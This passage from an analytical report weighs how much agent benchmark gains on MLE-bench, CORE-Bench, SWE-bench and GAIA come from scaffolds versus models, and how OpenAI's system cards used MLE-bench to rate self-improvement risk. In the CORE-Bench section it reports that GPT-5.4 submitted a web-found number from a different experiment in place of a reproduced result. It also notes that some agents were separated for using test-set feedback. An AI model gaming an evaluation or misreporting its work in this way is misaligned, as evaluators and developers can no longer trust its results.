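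Teams also tune a scaffold to the model they plan to use. The old pair and the new pair have therefore each had weeks of tuning, while a mixed pair is usually run without any. This lowers the scores of the mixed pairs and inflates the interaction. Whichever component is changed second, the scaffold or the model, then gets too much credit for the growth.

A scaffold can also change while keeping its name. On SWE-bench Verified, three submissions with the scaffold epam-ai-run and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. R&D-Agent's entries with o1-preview and GPT-5 are four months apart. If Microsoft improved the code in between, some of the 12.71 points credited to GPT-5 came from the scaffold.

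The time limit also fell, from 24 hours with o1-preview to 12 with GPT-5, which would reduce the measured gain. If doubling GPT-5's time added 9.3 points, as it did for PiEvolve, the total gain at equal hours would be 27.3 points, and the scaffold's share when the scaffold is changed first would fall from 29% to 19%.

Brilliantov and colleagues give similar reasons for distrusting the gains reported for new scaffolds. Models improved at the same time, published results rarely use more than three runs, and some of the reported gains are smaller than the variation between runs of the same agent.

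### The same runs under different cut-offs

All the shares so far divide the medal rate. The MARS team also counted valid submissions, results above the median human entry, and gold medals. For the change from AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro to MARS with Gemini 3 Pro, the scaffold's share depends on the cut-off:

| Result counted | Total gain | Scaffold first | Model first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
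| Valid submission | 14.3 | 69% | 112% | 90% |
| Above the median human | 25.8 | 48% | 69% | 59% |
| Any medal | 32.9 | 61% | 72% | 66% |
| Gold medal | 18.7 | 36% | 79% | 57% |

The scaffold's or the model's share of the growth can exceed 100% when the other's contribution is negative. For example, Gemini 3 Pro produced slightly fewer valid submissions than Gemini 2.5 Pro when both ran in the AIDE scaffold.

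The effect of MARS depended on the model most for gold medals. MARS raised the gold rate by 6.7 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 14.7 with Gemini 3 Pro, and the difference of 8 points is nearly four times its standard error. The corresponding difference for medals of any colour is within the noise, so the overall medal rate doesn't show how much more MARS helped the newer model win gold.

### Medals or percentiles

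Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer the percentile rank, which they calculate as

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the agent's place. Take a competition with 1,001 entries, where the top 100 win medals. An agent that climbs from 951st to 451st place raises its percentile from 5 to 55 and still has no medal. An agent that climbs from 101st to 100th gains a tenth of a percentile point and a full medal.

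They argue that medals hide progress on hard tasks and magnify noise for agents close to a cut-off. *MLE-World* uses percentiles for the same reasons. Medals could easily have hidden progress from AIDE to R&D-Agent on the Medium tasks, where both scaffolds won medals on about 9% of attempts with o1-preview. R&D-Agent may have produced much better predictors on those tasks without reaching bronze.

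The choice can decide which agent comes out ahead. On 30 competitions with a 24-hour limit, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report these results:

| Agent | Percentile rank | Any medal | Gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA₂ with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 ± 3.2 | 72.2% ± 4.7 | 41.1% ± 5.2 |
| Cobra Agent | 72.7 ± 0.7 | 78.9% ± 1.1 | 16.7% ± 3.3 |

Their own agent, AIRA₂, leads in percentile rank and gold medals, while Cobra Agent leads in medals overall, though by less than the margin of error. Cobra Agent used one GPU and AIRA₂ used eight. Brilliantov and colleagues found a smaller difference between percentile and medal results when they tested three parallel copies of Malena. The average percentile rose from 66.5 to 67.8 and the medal rate fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant.

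Percentiles have weaknesses too. On the three Low tasks where human scores are bunched together, the percentile is about as erratic as the medal. Percentile points are also harder to gain near the top, where the remaining competitors are stronger, but the average weights them all equally.

### A test of finer scores

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) checked whether finer scores separate agents better in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and sorted the top ten agents on each into tiers. An agent starts a new tier if it is significantly worse than the leader of the current one, so more tiers mean that the scores separate the agents better.

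On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, the finer contest scores split the top ten models into three tiers. A pass mark at the level of the median human put all ten in one tier, because the leading models passed almost every problem and got no credit for scoring above the mark.

MLE-bench gave the opposite result. Medals split the top ten into four tiers and the continuous score split them into three. Dong and colleagues calculated the continuous score for each competition as

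score = (agent's result − median human result) / (gold threshold − median human result)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. If the median human reached 80% accuracy and gold required 90%, an agent with 85% gets 0.5 and an agent with 92% gets 1.2. In some competitions a few agents beat the gold threshold by a wide margin, and one such result can count as much as three ordinary golds. These extreme values blurred the ranking. Medals also still had room to separate agents, since only 10.8% of the runs beat the gold threshold.

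This is evidence that medals aren't always the noisier measure, but it doesn't refute the case for percentiles. The continuous score gives zero to everything below the median human, so it also doesn't register an improvement from the 5th percentile to the 45th. A percentile can't exceed 100, which limits the influence of any one competition. Dong and colleagues tested percentiles on ALE-Bench and found that adding or removing models could reverse up to a third of the pairwise rankings. Those percentiles compared models with one another, whereas percentiles on MLE-bench compare agents with a fixed list of human entries, so a new agent can't change the scores of the others.

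The test covered the ten best agents, which all win many medals. But dividing the growth since 2024 between scaffold and model requires comparisons with much weaker agents, for which medals are least informative.

### Points or log-odds

Percentage points are suited to measuring how many more medals an agent wins. Log-odds are better for comparing changes from different starting scores, because five points mean more at 5% than at 50%. The choice also affects how much the scaffold's benefit appears to depend on the model. Replacing AIDE with MARS added 23.6 points with Gemini 3 Pro and 20.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two effects are almost equal in log-odds, because the switch multiplied the odds of a medal by 2.7 with the newer model and by 2.5 with the older one.

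However, the log-odds of an overall medal rate can mislead when agents win medals in some competitions nearly every time and in others never. ScienceFlow never won a medal in 21 of the 75 competitions. Its 70.2% medal rate is therefore an average of very different chances, and a better scaffold wouldn't multiply the odds by the same factor in every competition.

Calculating the shares separately for each competition would avoid this problem and show whether the new scaffold and the new model add medals in the same competitions or different ones. The grading reports that teams submit with their leaderboard entries contain the results needed, but three runs per competition give only a coarse estimate of the chance of a medal in each. The shares would also still depend on the starting point. On the Low tasks, Jiang and colleagues list a medal rate of 7.6% ± 2.6 for o1-preview without AIDE and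 36.4% ± 7.9 with it. If the chain to R&D-Agent with GPT-5 starts from the 7.6% instead of AIDE's leaderboard score, the scaffold's share on those tasks rises from 38% to 67%.

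## Experiments that change the model and the scaffold separately

The MLE-bench leaderboard never pairs the same two scaffolds with the same two models, but several research groups have run such combinations, on MLE-bench and elsewhere. They disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared, since the choice of scaffold will seem to matter less when the scaffolds are similar and the models are very different.

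### Six models in two scaffolds on MLE-bench

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) ran six models in two of Meta's AIRA-dojo scaffolds on all 75 competitions. One scaffold used greedy search and the other used Monte Carlo tree search. With 10 to 20 repetitions, the experiment came to about 11,000 runs and 264,000 GPU hours.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that agents with o3 or OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B, won more medals than agents with Llama Maverick, Devstral or CWM. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the search rule, but the search rule is only a small part of a scaffold, and Toledo and colleagues had already found that it made little difference. Audran-Reiss and colleagues plotted the medal rates without listing them, so we can't calculate the scaffold's share of any gain.

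Their main interest was how varied an agent's ideas are. They looked at the first five solutions an agent drafts for each competition and recorded the type of predictor in each, such as a decision-tree method or an image network. They then calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of drafts that use type *k*. Eight equally common types give an entropy of 3, and two give 1.

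Agents that varied their ideas more, as measured by entropy, tended to win more medals (correlation 0.57). But the roughly 150 data points come from only six models, so the correlation may mostly reflect that the three stronger models also vary their ideas more.

The scaffold also affects the variety of approaches a model tries. When o3 ran in AIDE, 70% of its first drafts used one of two types of predictor. In the greedy AIRA-dojo scaffold, the four most common types made up 68%. On the research tasks of *FML-bench* (2025), AIDE and another scaffold, TheAIScientist, explored more widely than Claude Code and did better overall.

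To test whether more varied ideas raise scores, Audran-Reiss and colleagues kept DeepSeek-R1 as the model and changed the prompts. AIRA-dojo's usual prompts ask for varied ideas, starting with simple ones, while the altered prompts asked for similar ideas. On the 22 Low tasks, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with greedy search and from 47.0% to 38.6% with tree search, which is one to two fewer medals per pass through the tasks.

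About half of the loss came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. Agents with the altered prompts kept trying a language model called T5 and ran out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they tried other approaches as well.

With greedy search, the loss of 6.9 points is slightly larger than the 5.7 points that Toledo and colleagues gained by replacing AIDE's prompts. Encouraging variety may explain much of that gain, although asking for similar ideas probably does more harm than leaving out the encouragement. If a later model varied its ideas without being prompted to, this part of the scaffold would add little.

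### Praxist and Claude Code on the same machines

In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) compared their agent Praxist with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, on all 75 competitions. In each round of work, Praxist runs several workers in parallel to test deliberately different ideas, and sorts the results into findings to build on, check again or avoid.

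| | Praxist with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Medals | 60 (80.0%) | 55 (73.3%) |
| Gold medals | 49 | 34 |
| Cost of model calls | $3,054 | $38,370 |

Claude Code ran with Opus 4.8 and Praxist with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same pool of machines, so the comparison can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Separating them would require also running each scaffold with the other's model. If Claude Code would have won fewer medals with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Praxist's advantage with that model is larger than five medals. The cost difference has the same problem, because it depends on each model's price and on how much each scaffold uses its model.

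A gap of five medals between single runs is also small, given that ScienceFlow's three runs differed by up to three medals. The gap of 15 gold medals is less likely to be due to chance.

During a Praxist run, an external program scores each worker's result. Praxist's 80.0% is comparable with Pro² Agent's 76.0% only if the scoring program used validation data and not the hidden test data.

### Reproducing published research

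CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark and ran several agents on the resulting 39 tasks. Three of the models ran in three scaffolds each:

| Model | Scaffold from the model's developer | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
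| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 84.6% | 51.3% |

CORE-Agent solved every task with Opus 4.6 but barely half with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's Codex CLI, also running GPT-5.4, solved 37 of 39. Because CORE-Agent's results depend so much on the model, a single score can't describe how good it is.

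The four scores for the two Opus models in OpenCode and CORE-Agent show an extreme interaction between model and scaffold. Going from Opus 4.5 in OpenCode to Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent adds 17.9 points, or seven tasks, but changing only the model or only the scaffold adds nothing. The whole gain therefore appears with the second change, regardless of which is made first.

Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why the scaffolds differed. CORE-Agent often led models to read numbers off chart images. GPT-5.4 did this for 56% of its answers in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex CLI. Answers read from charts were right 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the model read the chart because it had abandoned the code.

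The scaffolds also differed in how agents dealt with broken code. Agents using Codex CLI found the fault and repaired it 82% of the time, compared with 49% for agents using CORE-Agent. Agents that made these direct repairs succeeded on 95% of attempts, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the program from scratch.

A model can make up for a fault in its scaffold. On one task in CORE-Agent, the links to the input data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 noticed the bad links, replaced them and ran the code.

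Equal scores can reflect different abilities. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since each combination of model and scaffold ran only once.

Nadgir and colleagues concluded that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". The interaction is hard to dismiss for GPT-5.4, whose scores in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI differ by 17 tasks. It is less certain for the Opus models, partly because the amount of reasoning allowed also varied. For example, extended reasoning in OpenCode was on for Opus 4.5 but off for Opus 4.6.

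### Why two studies of variance disagree

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the model and the scaffold each contributed to the variation in scores. They attributed almost all of the combined contribution to the model. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss 120B on the same tasks, each in two scaffolds, for more than 25,000 runs in total. The tasks came from Corral, a set of test environments covering eight scientific areas, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution.

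The researchers estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from separate question-and-answer tests. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and how detailed the instructions were. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task environment and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

The 1.5% reflects the choice of scaffolds. Both were simple loops in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Neither kept a tree of solutions or managed parallel workers, as many MLE-bench scaffolds do. The models differed much more, with more than a year between the versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

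Ríos-García and colleagues also gave the model much stronger help by inserting steps from an earlier successful run into its conversation. In the machine learning environment, one or two steps were enough to beat the usual success rate. In chemical analysis and other areas that depend on forming and testing hypotheses, the model needed almost the complete solution. Large scaffold gains on MLE-bench may therefore not carry over to other kinds of research.

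Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, found that scaffolds explain more variance than models. They analysed existing results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models in more than one scaffold on benchmarks for coding, web use and scientific work. Their data covered 18 models, and the calculation had three steps:

1. They predicted each score, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. This explained about 52% of the variance, after adjustment for the number of parameters.
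2. They added a separate term for each model and measured how much more variance the prediction explained.
3. They removed those terms, added one for each scaffold instead and measured the improvement again. It was larger than in step 2.

Controlling for cost favours the scaffolds in this comparison. Stronger models usually cost more, so the cost term in step 1 can account for much of their advantage before the model terms are considered. If one model costs ten times as much as another and scores higher in every scaffold, the calculation may attribute most of the difference in score to cost. The result is useful for choosing an agent on a fixed budget, but it doesn't mean that scaffolds matter more than models for the highest possible score.

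Most of the scaffolds were built for a single benchmark, so their advantages may not extend beyond it. The comparisons also depend heavily on one general-purpose scaffold that served as the baseline, and the other scaffolds' gains would have been smaller against a better one.

Even so, in the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, a benchmark of general research and office tasks, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. A randomly chosen pair of models ranked in the same order under both scaffolds only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

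### Score ranges on SWE-bench Verified

Liu and colleagues compared how much scores in the public SWE-bench Verified submissions vary when either the model or the scaffold stays the same. For models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. For a fixed scaffold, the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points. The 3.6-point difference between these medians is smaller than the median range of 5.4 points across repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold.

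Such ranges also grow with the number of entries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, appeared in nine scaffolds and had a range of 29.8 points.

Liu and colleagues then fitted a formula in which each score is the sum of an overall average, a scaffold effect and a model effect. The fit had an R² of 0.989, but it is a weak test of whether the two effects add up, because it used 16 parameters (one for the average, nine for the scaffolds and six for the models) and covered only 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models. With that many parameters, random scores would give an R² of about 0.79 on average. The standard correction for the number of parameters lowers 0.989 to about 0.95.

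The interactions Liu and colleagues found in direct tests are better evidence that they often don't. The fitted formula also reversed the order of the medians, giving a range of 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models. The data therefore show that both the model and the scaffold matter, but not which matters more.

### Ranking agents and ranking models

A leaderboard can rank agents reliably without reliably ranking the models inside them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, by Hardy, Azam and colleagues, measured this difference using about 30,000 task attempts, mostly from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which do not include MLE-bench.

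They defined the reliability of a model ranking as

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

where *t* is the number of tasks and *s* the number of scaffolds. M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because models do better on different tasks, S the variance that arises because they do better in different scaffolds, and E is everything else. A reliability of 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking.

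Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term but leaves S/s unchanged. If S is as large as M, a test with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, even with infinitely many tasks. With three scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.75.

On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of agent rankings ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, and the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

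The researchers also estimated how closely rankings of the same models agree between two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, the version of CORE-Bench that Nadgir and colleagues later corrected. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

The high reliability estimate for CORE-Bench Hard and Gundlach and colleagues' finding that models rank in nearly opposite orders with CORE-Agent and Claude Code on that benchmark can both be true. The Claude Code results are for Claude models, which are so close in ability that their ranking changes easily, while the reliability estimate covers 34 models, including much weaker ones.

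In the pooled data, Hardy and colleagues found no clear sign that either models or scaffolds affected overall scores more than the other. Scaffolds probably had more influence than models on which tasks an agent solved (estimated probability 84%). This fits the CORE-Bench result in which Opus 4.5 got the same score in two scaffolds but solved different tasks.

### Whether a scaffold's advantage lasts

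Teams can move their existing scaffolds to a new model, but those scaffolds may not keep the same advantage over simpler ones. Separately, the older model's score can still grow for as long as people can use that model.

On MLE-bench, MARS kept its large lead over AIDE when the MARS team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, which came out eight months later. But AIDE doesn't let the model run its own commands, so it makes little use of newer models' greater skill at this, which is one of their main improvements. Malena, a simple agent that does let the model run commands, is a more demanding baseline. None of the four elaborate scaffolds that Brilliantov and colleagues tested beat it with the strongest models.

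On CORE-Bench, Claude Code solved three more tasks than CORE-Agent with Opus 4.5 but three fewer with Opus 4.6. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, however, reports that each of three coding scaffolds had its own typical failures, such as idle loops in OpenCode, which recurred with both models tested.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, thinks scaffold gains shrink as models improve because better models need less help. As an example, it found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, the weaker model. But the difference between those figures is small, and they cover only two models.

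Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the same idea with five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results; one that writes a complete plan before acting; and one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. Before collecting the data, he published his predictions, including that the scaffold would affect the strongest models least.

Starace had expected the choice of scaffold to matter most for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It did on GAIA's easiest level, but not on the second level, where the scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models, by 28 points, the largest effect in the experiment. On the same level, the scaffold changed the score of GPT-5.5, also among the strongest, by only 6 points.

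The 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the software connecting the scaffold to Anthropic's models. It is 14 points if those attempts count as wrong answers. The ReAct scaffold also had different tools from the other two, and Starace switched off extended reasoning for every model to save money. Models that reason at length might have gained less from a scaffold that makes them plan.

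### Training the benefit into the model

A laboratory can train a model to do by itself what a scaffold previously made it do. If a scaffold improves results by asking the model to plan or to check its answer, the laboratory can reward the model during training for doing so unprompted. The next model alone then scores closer to what the old model scored with the scaffold, and the scaffold improves its score less.

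METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found early evidence that training can have a larger effect than changes to the scaffold (METR, 2024). It tested successive versions of GPT-4 on a mixed set of fairly easy agent tasks. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own attempts to improve the agent, with better prompts and tools and with extra computation guided by a separate scoring model, helped less.

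The comparison shows what one outside group achieved with modest effort, but it doesn't set a limit on what many teams can achieve. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's training taught GPT-4 the same things that METR's changes supplied.

METR later found that more specialised scaffolds added little. Its main measure is an agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial scaffolds with METR's own. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, essentially a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

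Triframe is a more elaborate scaffold than ReAct. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR developed it in 2024 for o1-preview. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 still does better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct.

The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage. Their makers designed them for work with a human user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan until it had completed every item on its list. METR's connection to both scaffolds was also imperfect. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result, so a shortage of tokens was probably not the cause.

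The tie may partly reflect how well METR's scaffolds suited its own tasks, which it had worked with for several years. According to Starace, METR had spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others. Still, the result counts against the idea that a popular commercial scaffold will automatically raise a model's score.

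Malena's results on MLE-bench fit the same explanation, since its model has to plan, test and revise by itself. But we can't tell whether laboratories trained these skills deliberately or the skills came with general improvements in the models.

### Models and scaffolds that improve together

A laboratory can also make a scaffold more valuable by training the model to work inside it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude in Claude Code and then adjust Claude Code to suit the new Claude. Outside teams can change their own scaffolds but can rarely afford to train a leading model to fit them.

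The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.3 is "optimized for agentic coding tasks in Codex or similar environments". The words "similar environments" matter because a model that learns to use a command line in Codex may use one equally well in another company's scaffold.

*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment on MLE-bench in which a model was trained for a particular role. In its scaffold, one model writes code and another suggests ideas when asked. Training the second model, the small Qwen3-8B, by trial and error on ten competitions made the agent score better on other competitions than it did when the same model was only prompted. The runs lasted at most an hour and left out the High tasks, so the conditions were far from those of the leaderboard.

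The evidence from commercial scaffolds is mixed. GPT-5.4 did better on CORE-Bench in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in either independent scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues found exceptionally high scores for Claude models in Claude Code on an earlier version of the benchmark. They note that they can't tell from their data whether joint training was the reason. The near-tie METR found with Opus 4.5 is evidence against a large advantage for Claude Code, at least on long tasks without a human user.

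Opus 4.6 is a clearer counterexample, because it got a perfect score on CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent, which Anthropic did not build, but left three tasks unsolved in Anthropic's own Claude Code. A developer that tests a new model only in its own scaffold can therefore miss results that the model would get in an outside one.

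## What a developer reported before release and what others reached later

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the safety tests it ran beforehand. The card includes ratings under the company's Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches High in any of these areas, OpenAI has to add safeguards against severe harm. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, defines High in self-improvement as equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer". OpenAI used MLE-bench as one of the tests for the self-improvement rating.

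### Thirty competitions instead of 75

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) includes no MLE-bench result. ChatGPT agent is a model related to o3 that can use a web browser and a command line. OpenAI tested its research skills with interview questions, software repairs, code changes that OpenAI employees had made, and PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces AI papers from scratch. OpenAI found no improvement over earlier models.

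Three weeks later, OpenAI included MLE-bench in the GPT-5 system card. ChatGPT agent scored highest of the models compared, at 9%, so GPT-5 scored at most 9%.

These scores cover only 30 of the 75 competitions. OpenAI described the 30 as some of the most interesting and diverse among those "<50GB and <10h", but did not explain whether the hours are human working time or computing time. It also did not say why it used a subset. Cost is a likely reason, since running 30 competitions once at 24 hours each takes 720 GPU hours, compared with 1,800 for all 75.

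Nine percent of 30 is 2.7 medals, so the figure is probably an average over several runs. It is also surprisingly low, since o1-preview, using AIDE, had won medals on 16.9% of its attempts at all 75 competitions ten months earlier. Either the 30 competitions are harder than the rest, or OpenAI's scaffold got less out of the newer models than AIDE got out of o1-preview. The card's description of the test mentions a virtual machine, a GPU and a 24-hour limit, which OpenAI extended to 100 hours in some experiments, but it doesn't name the scaffold.

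OpenAI kept the subset for its next models and called it MLE-bench-30 in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model. In March 2026, OpenAI left GPT-5.3-Codex out of the comparison for GPT-5.4 because of infrastructure problems. In April, it used 30 competitions again for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Date of card | MLE-bench result, as described in the text | Other research tests | High in self-improvement? |
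|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Jul 2025 | not included | 4 | no improvement found |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | no higher than ChatGPT agent's 9% | 5 | not met |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | similar to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 | ruled out |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Dec 2025 | below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, above GPT-5 | 3 | ruled out |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | significantly above the models compared | 2 | ruled out |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | above GPT-5.4 | 3 | see below |

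From GPT-5.2 on, OpenAI plotted the scores in charts and, in the text, only compared them with other models' scores. Its descriptions of the test for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also no longer include a time limit.

The GPT-5.5 card's self-improvement assessment rules out High, but the sentence that states this conclusion names GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.5. The paragraph matches the one in the previous card word for word, so OpenAI probably copied it and forgot to change the name.

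### Why OpenAI replaced the original benchmark

In mid-2026, OpenAI introduced MLE-Bench Revised, a 72-problem version of the benchmark, in the card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI kept the original tasks that best separated models and replaced those that were too easy or uninformative with problems from 2025 and 2026. One new task comes from a 2025 contest on building a "virtual cell", held by the Arc Institute, a biology research institute. A model is also less likely to have seen winning solutions to recent problems in training.

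The rules also changed to let an agent submit up to three times during a run and see its test-set score each time. On the original benchmark, OpenAI had moved two agents to a separate list for using test-set feedback. A result obtained with this feedback can't be compared with a medal rate from the leaderboard, even though three scores carry far less information than a score for every script and Kaggle's human entrants often get more than three.

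OpenAI also replaced medals with a percentile. It first runs a scaffold that spends extra computation on each problem to produce a set of reference solutions that do well on the hidden test data. It then runs the model without that scaffold and ranks the model's solution against the set. A solution that beats 30 of 100 reference solutions, for example, has a percentile of about 30. This avoids the all-or-nothing medal cut-offs, but the scale depends on the private scaffold. A better scaffold would produce better reference solutions, so the same model would get a lower percentile.

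OpenAI changed the rest of its research tests at the same time. It dropped the test based on employees' code changes because models were close to the maximum score. It also dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, because some of the problems turned out to be impossible under the test conditions. The new tests include speeding up the training of a small language model and improving an existing model through further training.

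GPT-5.6 stayed below the High level in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first publicly released model to reach that level in November 2026, according to the card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, had already rated GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High, but for cybersecurity.

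### The pre-release scores next to public ones

The table sets OpenAI's own figures beside the best later results on the full benchmark, from the leaderboard and the papers published since.

| Model | OpenAI's figure | Best later public figure | Do the conditions match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16.9% on 75 tasks, published after release | 22.4% (R&D-Agent) | tasks and hours match, hardware does not |
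| ChatGPT agent | 9% on 30 tasks | none | no pair |
| GPT-5 | at most 9% on 30 tasks | 39.6% on 75 tasks (Operand) | no |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | scores on 30 tasks, in charts | none with one of these models alone | no pair |
| GPT-5.6 | percentile on 72 revised tasks | none | no pair |

GPT-5 is the only model with both a pre-release figure and a later public one, but subtracting one from the other would be misleading. The task sets differ, and the text of the card doesn't make clear whether the 9% is for one attempt or the best of several, since OpenAI lists both as possible measures. Operand's agent used other companies' models as well as GPT-5, and R&D-Agent, which used only GPT-5, had half as much time.

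The two percentages alone don't prove that the jump from 9% to almost 40% is mostly real. Operand's score amounts to about 30 medals per pass, and 45 competitions lie outside OpenAI's subset. In principle, all of those medals could have come from competitions that OpenAI left out, though this is very unlikely.

Anyone with the list of 30 competitions could use the leaderboard's grading reports to recalculate the public scores on those competitions alone. The scores would then cover the same tasks, although the scaffold, hours and hardware would still differ.

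The comparison with o1-preview is much closer, but that figure isn't a pre-release assessment. OpenAI published it almost four weeks after releasing the model, in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The largest gains on the leaderboard came with Google's models, which OpenAI's cards don't cover. So we can't use the cards to work out how far outsiders raised a score above the developer's own pre-release measurement.

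### How OpenAI ruled out High for GPT-5.2

OpenAI based its conclusion about GPT-5.2 on four tests together:

- **Employees' code changes.** An agent gets the code as it was before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests check the result. GPT-5.2 had the best score of any OpenAI model so far.
- **MLE-bench.** GPT-5.2 scored about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 30 competitions.
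- **PaperBench.** On 10 papers, GPT-5.2 was one percentage point behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best model.
- **OpenAI-Proof Q&A.** GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was again the best, with only 8%.

OpenAI set no pass mark in the text for any of the four tests, so we don't know what medal rate would have changed its conclusion. It later dropped the last test because some of the problems were unsolvable, so the low scores were partly due to flaws in the test. This weakens what otherwise looks like the strongest evidence that the model isn't a good research engineer, which is that it could explain fewer than two of 20 real research problems. OpenAI doesn't state in the GPT-5.6 card how many problems were affected.

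The test was also too small to separate models. In the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.4 mini scored 7.5% and the full GPT-5.4 scored 4.2%. The gap is less than one question out of 20, so it probably doesn't mean that the smaller model is better at research.

If someone had tripled GPT-5.2's medal rate on MLE-bench a few months after release, OpenAI probably would not have had to change its rating on that evidence alone. MLE-bench scaffolds mostly rely on a validation score to pick the best script. There is no such score when looking for the cause of a failed training run, so the same scaffold might not help much on the other tests. A much higher medal rate would still have removed one of the four reasons for ruling out a High rating.

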